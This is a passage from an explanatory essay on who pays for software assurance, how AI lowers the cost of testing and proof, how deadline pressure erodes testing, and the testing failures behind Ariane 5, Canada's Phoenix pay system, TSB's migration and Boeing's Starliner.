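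Intel then invested heavily in formal verification, particularly of arithmetic. For the Core i7 processor, released in 2008, its engineers made proof the main check on the execution units, which carry out calculations, and dropped much of the usual testing there. Chips are good candidates for proof because their makers can rarely correct a wiring fault with a patch, and the number of chips to replace grows with sales. Arithmetic also has an unusually clear specification, since everyone agrees what the answer to a division should be.

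### Who pays for assurance

Intel paid for proof because it had borne the cost of a recall. In release-date model terms, Intel's share of the cost of a late repair was close to 100%. Carmakers and makers of implanted medical devices are in a similar position if they have to replace or update their products one by one.

Aircraft makers would pay for some assurance even without regulation, since a crash could ruin them. But when a regulator can keep an aircraft on the ground, a supplier can't win the contract by leaving out Level A work, and its rivals have to pay for the same work. Companies may still spend their money on whatever the certifier checks, even when other measures would do more good. Jackson reports that Microsoft spent more on Common Criteria certification for its operating systems than on its own security measures, though it believed the certification did far less good.

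NASA was a single customer that specified the software, paid for it and bore the consequences of failure. The software controlled a $4 billion vehicle, and the crew's lives depended on it. Before each flight, a senior manager of the software group signed a statement that it would not endanger the vehicle or crew. Fishman met a programmer who had left the group to write software for cutting memory chips, where a mistake could destroy valuable wafers. He found no meetings, no record-keeping and constant pressure for speed, and he returned to the Shuttle group within months.

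A powerful customer can also ask for more reliability than anyone can demonstrate. According to Jackson, the FAA once specified no more than three seconds of downtime a year for a new air-traffic control system, though just collecting the data to show that the system met this limit would have taken ten years. The FAA later relaxed the limit to five minutes, then cancelled the system after spending several billion dollars.

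Buyers of ordinary software have none of these advantages. The National Research Council noted that Apple and Adobe sold programs "as is", that Google offered no warranty, and that Microsoft promised only that its software would perform substantially as described for 90 days. Each customer's loss is usually too small to justify paying for a proof, even if all customers' combined losses are many times its cost. Proving a small component that many products share, such as a microkernel, is more promising because the cost of the proof doesn't rise with the number of users.

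### What AI makes cheaper

More companies would buy assurance if it cost less, and AI now does some of the work. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati, Harman and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plants faults in the code of Meta's apps and has a language model write tests that catch them. In trials, engineers accepted 73% of the tests but judged only 36% relevant to privacy, which was the system's purpose.

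Cheap tests are useful only if they check for the right behaviour. Heimdahl and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which tests generated just to satisfy a coverage rule usually found fewer faults than the same number of random tests. A model that generates tests from the faulty calendar program might record 29 February 2100 as the expected result, so the program would pass.

Proof is less vulnerable to this kind of carelessness, because a computer checks every step against the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave AI models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, and on 27% in Lean, which automates less. On an older set of Dafny problems, the success rate had risen from 68% to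 96% in a year. Most of these programs were short, but models have since handled larger ones. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, a mathematician who works on Lean, used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

These results measure success, not cost, but seL4 gives an idea of how much AI could save. About six of the eight person-years for a second kernel would go into verification. If AI did 90% of that work, the total would fall to about 2.6 person-years, less than the estimate for an ordinary kernel with no proof. The savings on maintenance could matter even more. Heimdahl and colleagues report that Airbus and the aircraft maker Dassault saved nothing the first time they replaced some unit tests with proof. The savings came later, when they could rerun a proof after a change instead of rewriting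 many tests.

Vendors of earlier forms of automation promised more than their tools delivered. One company that sold tools for generating code from a model of the software claimed that they could cut development costs by 60%, with half of that saving coming from eliminating unit tests. Heimdahl and colleagues thought this unrealistic. The tools could guarantee that the code matched the model, but somebody still had to check whether the model was right.

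The same is true of a proof that AI writes. People still have to check its assumptions about the hardware and, above all, decide what the system should do. The main requirement for zlib fits in one sentence, but that sentence is incomplete, since a program that copied every file unchanged would satisfy it. The Shuttle's requirements filled 40,000 pages, and nobody has a complete specification for the behaviour of an AI model. Heimdahl and colleagues cite a 2013 talk in which the computer scientist John Rushby said that every software incident reported in commercial avionics so far had come from incorrect requirements for components.

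Engineers at the avionics company Rockwell Collins saw how hard it is to get even one requirement right. They required that pressing an autopilot's heading switch select heading mode if it was not already selected, which everyone considered well established. When they tried to prove that their design met this requirement, the verification tool found two exceptions. A more urgent event might arrive at the same moment, or the pilot might press the switch on the standby side of the system. The requirement was at fault in both cases, but the tool could show only that the design did not meet it, so the engineers had to decide which one to change. They then had to define which events counted as more urgent.

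## What deadlines do to testing inside organisations

A company can plan and pay for a sensible amount of testing and still not get it, because if earlier work overruns and the release date stays fixed, testers have to decide what to leave out. Researchers have studied how this pressure affects testing, mostly by running experiments with students and examining records of finished projects.

### Fewer faults, but more per hour

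In *More Testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012) asked students on a testing course in Finland to test part of a text editor that contained 24 planted faults as well as its own. Each student had two hours in the first year, while a different class in the second year had no time limit.

| | Two-hour limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 79 | 51 |
| Average hours spent | 2 | 9.87 |
| Faults found per student | 7.58 | 11.28 |
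| Faults found per hour | 3.79 | 1.14 |
| Share of reports that were valid | 82% | 73% |

The students with a time limit found fewer faults in total but more per hour. This can happen because even a single tester finds fewer new faults per hour as testing goes on. If the two classes were equally able, the first two hours produced 7.58 faults and the next 7.87 hours only 3.7 more, or about one every two hours. A tester who worked steadily and gradually ran out of faults they could notice would produce much the same figures, so the higher hourly rate is not evidence that pressure made anyone a better tester.

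A manager who cuts a tester's time from ten hours to two will lose about a third of the faults that the tester would have found, but giving the saved hours to other testers more than makes up for the loss. When Mäntylä and Itkonen combined the reports of students limited to two hours each, two students found an average of 12.07 different faults in a total of four hours, slightly more than one unhurried student found in nearly ten. Five students found an average of 19.32 in a total of ten hours. People notice different faults, and they probably stop seeing problems in a feature they have tested all day.

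The drawback is that five testers often report the same fault. Only 42% of the five students' reports were both valid and new, which matters if someone has to remove the duplicates by hand. The comparison is also rough, because the first class worked in a supervised room, while students in the second worked alone and reported their own hours.

*Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) reports a better-controlled experiment in which most of the 54 students worked once under pressure and once without it. They reviewed the requirements for a cash machine or a web shop and wrote test cases. To create pressure, the researchers multiplied a student's score by 1.8 for finishing in five minutes, by 1 for 45 minutes and by 0.2 for 85 minutes. Hurried students found 4.32 mistakes on average and unhurried students 4.77, a difference that could be due to chance. Hurried students found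 more mistakes per hour, 5.90 compared with 4.32, and their test cases were just as good.

Mäntylä and colleagues reported that students who spent longer looking for mistakes found more of them, but that those who felt more rushed did not find fewer. They concluded that pressure is harmful because it leaves people less time, not because it makes them worse at spotting mistakes.

Time pressure may not make people faster at harder work. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of 102 papers, describes an experiment in which students had to write database queries. Time pressure did not make them any faster, and they got fewer queries right. People can search a text editor faster if they have to, but they can't necessarily solve a problem faster, and designing a test that would expose a subtle fault is probably more like writing a query. At one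 telecoms company, time pressure was the root cause of 40% of all faults and 70% of faults in algorithms.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a paper about pathologists, cites an experiment by Salman and colleagues in which time pressure did not significantly strengthen software testers' tendency to choose tests that they think the program will pass.

### Records of real projects

Experiments last a few hours, but a project may be under pressure for months. Nan and Harter (2009) studied 66 projects of that length in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*. They measured pressure by how far a customer had bargained down the team's own estimate. If a team estimates ten months and the customer bargains it down to eight, the schedule pressure is 20%.

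According to Kuutila and colleagues, projects took the least time and effort under moderate budget pressure, and more of both when the pressure was severe. Projects under more schedule pressure were shorter and took somewhat less effort, but had more faults for their size. Those under more budget pressure had fewer faults for their size. These fault figures are simple correlations that don't account for other differences between the projects. An earlier study, *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003), found no significant effect on quality.

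Records from other projects also conflict. One study of 58 projects found that schedule pressure reduced effort, while another found that it raised costs and left clients less satisfied. Cataldo used uneven monthly workloads as a sign of time pressure, and his model predicted 47% more faults when workloads were most uneven than when they were least uneven. Yet Hale and colleagues found no significant increase in faults on projects with shortened schedules. Kuutila and colleagues count nine papers in which pressure reduced quality and three in which it appeared to improve it, though some results on both sides could easily be due to chance.

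Part of the disagreement may come from when researchers stop counting effort. In most project records, moderate pressure appears to save effort, whereas most of the simulation models in the review assume that a compressed schedule increases it. In those models, developers under pressure skip reviews and tests, and the faults they miss have to be repaired later. A study that ends on the delivery date would count the effort saved but not the later repairs.

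### Firefox moves to a six-week cycle

Mozilla switched its Firefox browser from long release cycles to a new version every six weeks, which allows a before-and-after comparison. Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues examined the effect on quality in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*. According to Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2017), in *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions*, the number of bugs did not increase, but the number described as "showstoppers" did.

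*On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues, 2013) analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 system tests, most of them manual, across five traditional and nine rapid releases at Mozilla. Testers ran the whole set of tests before a traditional release, but before a rapid one they covered fewer features and examined the riskiest ones more deeply. Mozilla also found it harder to build a large community of testers on the rapid schedule and had to hire more contractors.

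Testing the riskiest features first is a sensible use of limited time. But testers can only prioritise the risks they know about, and a change to one feature can break another that nobody thought was related. This might explain why showstoppers became more common when bugs in general did not, though one project isn't enough evidence to be sure.

A six-week cycle brings deadlines closer together but also makes them softer. A feature that misses one release can go into the next six weeks later, whereas an 18-month cycle would delay it 13 times as long. Developers on the shorter cycle therefore have less reason to force a feature in unfinished. Kuutila and colleagues suspect that such soft deadlines reduce the harm from time pressure.

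Faster releases did not always get repairs to users sooner. *The impact of switching to a rapid release cycle*, a study of 72,114 Firefox issue reports, found that issues developers had already addressed took a median of 50 days longer to get into a release after the switch to rapid releases. A literature review by Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, in *On rapid releases and software testing*, found little empirical evidence for the claimed benefits or drawbacks of rapid releases.

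### Hidden shortcuts

Project records don't show shortcuts that people keep to themselves. *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (INFORMS, 2001) describes a case known to Robert Austin of Harvard Business School, in which a team was running late with software for a new factory. The developers took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, but by then their part in the failure would be less obvious. They met the deadline. A few months later the software failed as they had expected, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

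Austin modelled this kind of choice as a game in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*. Two developers work for a manager who can't detect shortcuts. Each has a probability p of getting a deadline they can't meet with good work, and must then either report a delay or take a shortcut. A developer who is late when the other is on time suffers a career penalty, C. If only one takes a shortcut, both suffer a smaller penalty, Q1, because the product is worse. If both do, each suffers Q2, which lies between Q1 and C.

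Suppose one developer has an impossible deadline and expects the other to be honest. The other will be on time with probability 1 − p, so reporting a delay costs (1 − p)C on average. A shortcut costs Q1. Honesty is therefore the better choice when

(1 − p)C ≤ Q1, or p ≥ 1 − Q1/C.

If C is 4 and Q1 is 2, the threshold is 50%. When only 40% of deadlines are impossible, a developer loses 2.4 by being honest and 2 by taking a shortcut, so the developer takes the shortcut. When 90% are impossible, an honest developer loses only 0.4, because the other developer is probably late too.

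Austin argued that the usual practice of adding slack to deadlines doesn't always protect quality, because the few people who still miss them stand out. He proposed making deadlines so tight that people routinely miss them and nobody looks bad for doing so. Managers would plan the project with a separate, more generous set of estimates.

Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021) tested this model in *Impact of time pressure on software quality* with students paid according to its rules. In the first experiment, 48 students only chose between the two options. In the second, 124 students had to write small web pages. The penalties put the threshold at 50%, so the model predicted that nobody would report a delay when 40% of deadlines were impossible, and that everybody would at 50% or above. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

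| Experiment | Impossible deadlines | Delays reported, as a share of impossible deadlines | Shortcuts per 100 deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 25% | 30 |
| Choices only | 60% | 58% | 25 |
| Choices only | 75% | 56% | 33 |
| Choices only | 90% | 79% | 19 |
| Web pages | 40% | 43% | 26 |
| Web pages | 50% | 55% | 24 |
| Web pages | 70% | 63% | 27 |
| Web pages | 90% | 60% | 36 |

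As Austin expected, students facing an impossible deadline were more honest when such deadlines were common, though in the second experiment a test for a trend across pairs of students was not significant. Basten and colleagues take the results as support for Austin's model. But the total number of shortcuts matters more to a manager, and in the second experiment students took the most shortcuts when 90% of deadlines were impossible. They were more honest than when 40% were impossible, but they had twice as many occasions to cheat.

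There is no sharp threshold because a developer who expects the other to take shortcuts also expects to be the only one reporting a delay and to suffer the career penalty every time. Taking a shortcut is then the better choice, however common impossible deadlines are. Harder deadlines make honesty worthwhile only for developers who trust their colleagues to be honest too.

Reducing the career penalty looks like a better remedy. If C fell from 4 to 2, a developer would never do worse by reporting a delay than by taking a shortcut, as long as the other developer was honest, and the manager wouldn't have to set impossible deadlines. Austin's remedy also suits only internal deadlines, since a company can't routinely miss the dates it has promised its customers. Some evidence favours slack too. Kuutila and colleagues describe a large software company that added unallocated time after every few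 weeks of development. Teams with these buffers kept to their schedules better and met their release dates.

### Rasmussen's unseen boundary

Austin's developers know that they are taking a shortcut. *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, describes how an organisation can also lose its margin of safety through changes that seem reasonable to everyone involved.

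Rasmussen pictured everyday work as moving around in a space with three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money past the first, people have more work than they can accept past the second, and accidents happen past the third. Managers keep cutting costs to stay away from the first boundary, and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs to stay away from the second. Both push work towards the third boundary, which people can't see until something goes wrong.

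Extra layers of protection can make that boundary even harder to see. If reviews, tests and a staged release would each catch a certain fault, a team can drop the reviews and notice no difference. Another team may shorten the release stages because it relies on the tests. Rasmussen saw this pattern in several disasters of the 1980s, including the gas leak at the Bhopal chemical plant and the capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge. In each case, many people had adapted their work to cost and time pressures without seeing how their changes combined.

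The review by Kuutila and colleagues describes a telecoms company with a technical problem that needed a company-wide solution. No team had the budget for one, so at least 12 teams each made the same cheap patch, which protected their own budgets but left the company with worse software.

In testing, feedback comes too slowly to correct such a drift. Suppose a set of tests catches a serious fault in one release out of 100, and a team drops those tests to save a day. The team has a 90% chance of getting through its next ten releases without a fault that those tests would have caught. By the rule of three, it would need 300 releases without such a fault to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 100. With a release every two weeks, that would take more than 11 years, and by then most of the people who made the decision would have left.

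Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would be enough, because the same pressures would use them up. He wanted organisations to make the boundary of safe operation visible so that people could tell when they were near it. A software company could do this by planting faults in its own program, as Meta does to generate tests, and checking whether its testing catches fewer of them each year.

### The Challenger launch

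The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a different mechanism when she studied the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) begins years before the accident. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the boosters' sealing rings, but it eroded one on the Shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, and they judged the risk acceptable. Similar damage on later flights fell within what they had already accepted.

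The damage then got worse. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found that soot had blown past the first ring in two joints. That April, gas burned through a first ring and eroded the backup. NASA responded with a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each flight. Each time a Shuttle came home safely, people came to regard the latest level of damage as normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

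The night before the launch, the forecast was for freezing weather. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest at which the joints had flown. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. After years of formal reviews had found the joints safe enough to fly, the engineers had to prove that the joints were unsafe.

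Before the Challenger accident, engineers looked mainly at flights with O-ring damage and left out the undamaged ones, which made the effect of temperature hard to see. The presidential commission that investigated the accident considered both, and found signs of damage on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, but on every colder one. CrowdStrike made a similar mistake in 2024, when it relied on four successful updates that had never used the faulty field.

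The Shuttle's 24 earlier flights had all returned safely, but this was weak evidence that it was safe. By the rule of three, 24 successes support only a claim that fewer than one flight in eight will fail. If each launch had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, there would still be a 62% chance of 24 successes in a row.

Vaughan found that people had mostly followed NASA's rules, reporting the damage, analysing it and signing the forms. She rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. In her account, schedule and cost pressure had done harm much earlier, by making it normal to keep flying while engineers worked on a known problem. If she was right, requiring approval for every exception gives little protection, since NASA had such a rule and people obeyed it.

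### Why testing is exposed

Testing is especially vulnerable to both kinds of decline, partly because it comes last. Suppose a project allows ten months for development and two for testing. If development takes 10% longer than planned and the release date doesn't move, the testers lose half their time. In the running example of a program with 1,250 faults, cutting testing from 161 days to 80 leaves 250 faults instead of 50.

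Testing also takes longest when earlier work has gone badly, because a rushed program has more faults to find. Kuutila and colleagues describe a survey of failed projects which found that the delivery date had affected the development process in 93% of them. In a separate survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle.

Another weakness is that nobody sees the failures that testing prevents. For *Exploring Emotional Intelligence in Software Testing*, Martinez Montes, Rajendran and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 testers in Sweden, in industries from banking to aviation. The testers said that their successes are invisible but that people blame them for the faults they miss. When requirements changed late, frustration sometimes led them to leave things untested. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, but they do show how testers can cut testing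 without any manager ordering it.

Many teams now test throughout development instead of in a separate phase at the end, which should ease the deadline pressure on testing. Martinez Montes and colleagues suggest that this change has also weakened testers' authority. When testing was a formal stage, the process gave testers the power to hold up a release. Now they often have to persuade their colleagues. A tester who wants another week can point only to a possible failure, while everyone can see the consequences of a delay.

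Shortcuts in testing are easier to hide than poor code, which remains in the codebase for others to find. A tester who glances at a result and marks it as passed leaves the same record as one who checked it properly.

### Would complex systems fail anyway?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways that nobody can foresee and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. On his account, an organisation running such a system could resist this kind of decline and still have a serious accident.

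Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The reactor was losing water, but the operators thought it had too much and reduced the flow. Each failure was minor, but together they caused the accident. Perrow added that safety devices can make matters worse because they add more parts that can interact.

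This is close to the FAA's point that engineers sometimes can't determine all the states of a complex system. If nobody can list the dangerous combinations, an extra month of testing will find few of them. But Perrow did not think his theory explained Challenger. Engineers knew which part was faulty and had warned about it, so he regarded the loss as an ordinary component failure. He also thought Vaughan paid too much attention to culture and too little to managers' power to overrule engineers.

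Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, reached a more hopeful view in the 1980s. They studied organisations that do dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents, including American air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. These became known as high-reliability organisations. They trained constantly and had people check each other's work. In a crisis, they let whoever knew most make the decision, whatever their rank.

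They also made it safe to report mistakes. In one story from the carrier Carl Vinson, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched. The next day his superiors praised him at a ceremony. In the terms of Austin's model, the Navy had replaced the career penalty for reporting a problem with a reward.

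However, the researchers chose these organisations because of their good records, and a good record can be partly luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined a similar record, that of American nuclear weapons, and found a series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a faulty circuit sounded the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed aircraft believing that war had begun.

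The theories are hard to test from accident reports alone. After a disaster, investigators can nearly always find a skipped check or an exception that someone approved, but they rarely look for the same things in organisations that had no accident. A fairer test would follow many organisations over time, whether or not they had an accident.

It would count against Rasmussen's account if companies faced years of growing pressure on costs and workload, made no special effort to protect their testing, and still tested as deeply as before. The Firefox evidence is ambiguous because testers covered fewer features after the change but tested some more deeply, and Mozilla spent more on contractors to keep testing going.

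Vaughan's theory predicts that managers will approve a team's request to release without a certain test more readily, and on less evidence, when earlier releases without that test went well. The theory would be wrong about a company whose managers examined the tenth request as hard as the first, and about any case in which private messages showed that managers understood the danger and released anyway. Companies that keep records of waived tests could check the prediction quite easily.

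Perrow's theory would be in doubt if complex, fast-moving systems had no more serious accidents than simpler systems with similar hazards, or if most accidents in the complex systems came from single faults that somebody had already reported. Air travel is already evidence against a strong version of the theory, because airliners have become far more complex since 1984 while fatal accidents per flight have become much rarer.

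The hopeful view would be wrong if organisations with the habits the Berkeley group described had as many accidents as others doing equally dangerous work. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers would have to identify those habits before counting the accidents.

The group that wrote the Shuttle's flight software worked for NASA on the same launch schedule as the booster engineers, but it treated each error as a reason to look for others. The booster engineers studied each case of damage mainly to decide whether the Shuttle could fly again. This informal comparison isn't quite fair, because software is easier to change than a rocket joint and the software group had a generous budget. Still, it suggests that two groups can face the same launch dates and respond very differently to early signs of trouble.

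## Four failures after tests were cut or left out

Official inquiries can show why people left out a test, because investigators can demand documents and question whoever decided. Four well-known failures came after somebody dropped or reduced a test. They involved a European rocket, a Canadian payroll system, a British bank's move to new computers and an American space capsule.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its main engine ignited, then broke up and exploded. Lions chaired the official inquiry, whose report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to guidance software reused from Ariane 4.

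The rocket had two guidance units, which measured its orientation and movement. Before launch, a routine in each unit aligned the sensors by working out which way was down and which was north. The routine had no use in flight. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart the countdown without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they preferred not to change software that worked.

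The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 4's flight path kept the number safely below that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large. The conversion failed and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a twentieth of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

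The engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables that might cause one. They protected four and left three unprotected to help keep the computer's workload under a target of 80%. They reasoned that these three either had a physical limit or a large margin of safety. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the guidance unit's specification.

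Two tests could have exposed the mistake. In one, the supplier would have fed a guidance unit simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. Lions concluded that this test would have revealed the fault, but the supplier did not run it, mainly because the specification didn't include the Ariane 5 trajectory.

The other opportunity came at a facility where engineers simulated complete flights using much of the real equipment. They had planned to include the real guidance units but decided in 1992 to use software models instead. They gave four reasons. The units would already have passed their own tests, and the facility couldn't generate precise enough signals for them. Engineers could simulate equipment failures only with a model. The units also worked in steps of one millisecond and the facility in steps of six, which would have complicated the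 connection. Lions accepted all four reasons as technically valid but thought it would have been better to sacrifice some precision and test the real units.

None of those reasons was cost or schedule, and the engineers made the decision four years before the launch. Lions doesn't give the cost of the test or of the lost rocket and payload. The method the engineers had originally chosen was the cheaper of two, though. Within about six weeks of the explosion, investigators ran the guidance software on a computer with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. They knew where to look by then, but the test can't have been very difficult.

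### Phoenix

In 2009 the Canadian government began replacing the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. The Treasury Board approved C$155 million to build and introduce the new software, later called Phoenix. In 2012 the contractor, IBM, put the cost at C$274 million. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the department in charge did not consider asking for more money. The three executives responsible for Phoenix worked with IBM to shrink the project to fit the budget.

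They removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including processing retroactive pay, which employees are owed when, for example, they have temporarily filled a superior's job. They decided not to test some of the remaining functions and assigned fewer people to the project. They also scheduled the second group of departments to start using Phoenix two months after the first instead of seven, which left little time to learn from the first group's problems.

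The department had listed 984 functions that payroll staff would need at launch. Auditors checked 111 of them and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, about 16 had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. If that sample was representative, roughly 400 of the 984 were missing or had failed. The department had also not tested the system as a whole.

The Phoenix plan included a pilot in which one department would try the new system while the old one continued to handle its pay. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects in critical functions, and they could not reschedule without delaying the launch. Phoenix went live in 34 departments in February 2016 and in another 67 that April.

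The Auditor General of Canada gives no cost for the pilot, but the project's own figures allow a rough estimate. The government expected to save $70 million a year, so a six-month delay would have cost $35 million in lost savings, plus the expense of keeping the old system going. The department had contributed to the cost of delay, because its plan replaced about 1,200 pay advisers with 550 staff at a new central office. Shortly before the launch, officials warned that they lacked the money and the pay advisers to keep the old system running.

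The failure cost far more than $35 million. By 2018, the Auditor General estimated that Phoenix had cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars. A year after the launch, 51% of employees had an error in their pay. By June 2017, uncorrected errors totaled more than $520 million in overpayments and underpayments, though that isn't the same as a loss of that amount.

A pilot would probably have exposed more faults, but the executives already knew about many serious ones. Fourteen departments had raised concerns. On 11 February 2016 the consultancy Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people correctly because nobody had fully tested it. Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay and running the old system alongside Phoenix. The executives did not consider Gartner's findings before the launch, and on 18 February they told the department's most senior official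 that everything was ready. Another firm had concluded that Phoenix was ready, but the executives had approved that firm's questions and list of interviewees.

More testing would not have solved every problem. The 460 pay advisers at the central office could handle about 150 employees' files each, but the plan assumed that Phoenix would let them handle 400.

The Auditor General, whose staff read ten senior executives' emails, concluded that the Phoenix executives had put schedule and cost ahead of functions and security.

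### TSB

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a new system built by a Sabadell subsidiary, SABIS. The system would run in two supposedly identical data centres. Both would serve customers at the same time, and either could take over if the other failed.

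TSB planned to test how the system coped with large numbers of customers by running both centres together. On 28 February 2018 its testing committee discussed using only one, and TSB at first kept to the plan. But according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), it then accepted a counter-proposal from SABIS to test one centre. TSB had already moved its cash machines and some other services to the new system, and testing both centres would have put the machines out of action for three to four hours. Staff made the decision informally and didn't document it, so this explanation comes from the later investigation.

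The law firm Slaughter and May, in a review quoted by Tech Monitor, found that the need to protect live services had limited what TSB could test. A separate test environment would have avoided this problem. The contract with SABIS had envisaged one, but TSB did not have it ready before the switchover.

TSB's problem lay in how its two data centres worked together. Suppliers had wrongly configured the equipment that shared out customers' requests, so a customer could log in at one centre and have the next request sent to the other. The second centre had no record of the login and told the customer that the session had expired. TSB's staff had tested only one centre because they reasoned that if one could carry the load, two would manage it easily. That was a fair argument about capacity, but a test on a single centre couldn't reveal the fault because every request went to the same place.

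The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) concluded that testing both centres would probably have found the fault. The Prudential Regulation Authority was more cautious and called the omission a lost opportunity to find some of the configuration problems. Telephone banking and the branches also had faults, which became worse when customers who couldn't get online turned to them.

The switchover date was a separate problem. TSB had first aimed for November 2017, a date it later admitted was "deliberately ambitious" and based on very little information. In September 2017 it decided to make a new plan. Nine days later, almost a month before the plan was finished, it announced that it would switch over in the first quarter of 2018. Consultants had just estimated that, at the current rate, checking that all the system's functions worked would take another 33 weeks, or 23 weeks with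 a reduced set of tests. In the new plan, TSB scheduled slightly more tests than the reduced set, with nearly all of them to finish by the end of December. The testing finished in April, after TSB had postponed some functions.

On 23 February 2018, five days before the testing committee met, Sabadell told investors that the switchover would take place on 21 April. TSB had planned to repeat its earlier tests once the code was complete, to check that later changes had not broken anything. It ran out of time, so it dropped this as a separate phase, though it did some of the work alongside other tests. Two weeks before the switchover, executives asked the bank's risk team to end its oversight so that it would not distract people from preparing.

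Delay would have been expensive. Increment's *What broke the bank* (2019) puts TSB's payments for the old system at £100 million a year. TSB had a reserve date in May, but the regulator thought that if TSB missed that too, the move would have to wait until at least August. At that rate, moving in August instead of April would have cost about £33 million more in payments. TSB also needed to move by June to keep its existing method of calculating how much capital it had to hold.

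The failure at TSB cost an estimated £330 million and locked about 1.9 million customers out of their accounts, according to QA Financial. TSB could not go back to the old system once it had moved its data, and did not return to normal until December.

People still disagree about who was to blame. In BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*, the former chief executive Paul Pester blames SABIS for testing only one centre and complains that the decision "was kept from me" and the board. The regulators agree that the decision never reached the board, but found that TSB's own IT staff had accepted the proposal and saw no risk in it. The final test report, which TSB circulated the day before the board met, did mention that the tests had used one centre, and gave this as a reason to expect better performance in live use.

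TSB (2019) pointed out that its board had relied on nine successful rehearsals and partial moves, and on a pilot with more than 1,600 staff. The pilot was fairly realistic but still did not lead anyone to the fault.

### Starliner

On 20 December 2019 Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on an uncrewed test flight to the International Space Station. About half an hour after lift-off, the capsule was due to fire its engines to reach a stable orbit. But it had set its clock from the rocket's computer hours before launch, when the rocket did not yet have the correct time. By the capsule's clock, the time for the burn had long passed, so the software skipped it. Controllers eventually sent the commands by hand, but by then the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station. It landed safely two days later.

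Boeing and the rocket's maker, United Launch Alliance, had simulated the launch together, but ended the simulation when the capsule separated from the rocket. Boeing tested the later parts of the mission separately. John Mulholland, the programme manager, said that running the joint simulation some minutes longer would have exposed the fault, according to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*. The tests of later parts presumably had to start with a correctly set clock, so they could not show that the capsule would reach those parts with the wrong time.

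Mulholland said that a single run from launch to docking would take more than 25 hours, and that the team had thought it more logical to test the mission in pieces. He denied that they had taken shortcuts and said the decision was "definitely not a matter of cost", according to Space Daily's *Boeing says longer Starliner software tests could have prevented flight failure*.

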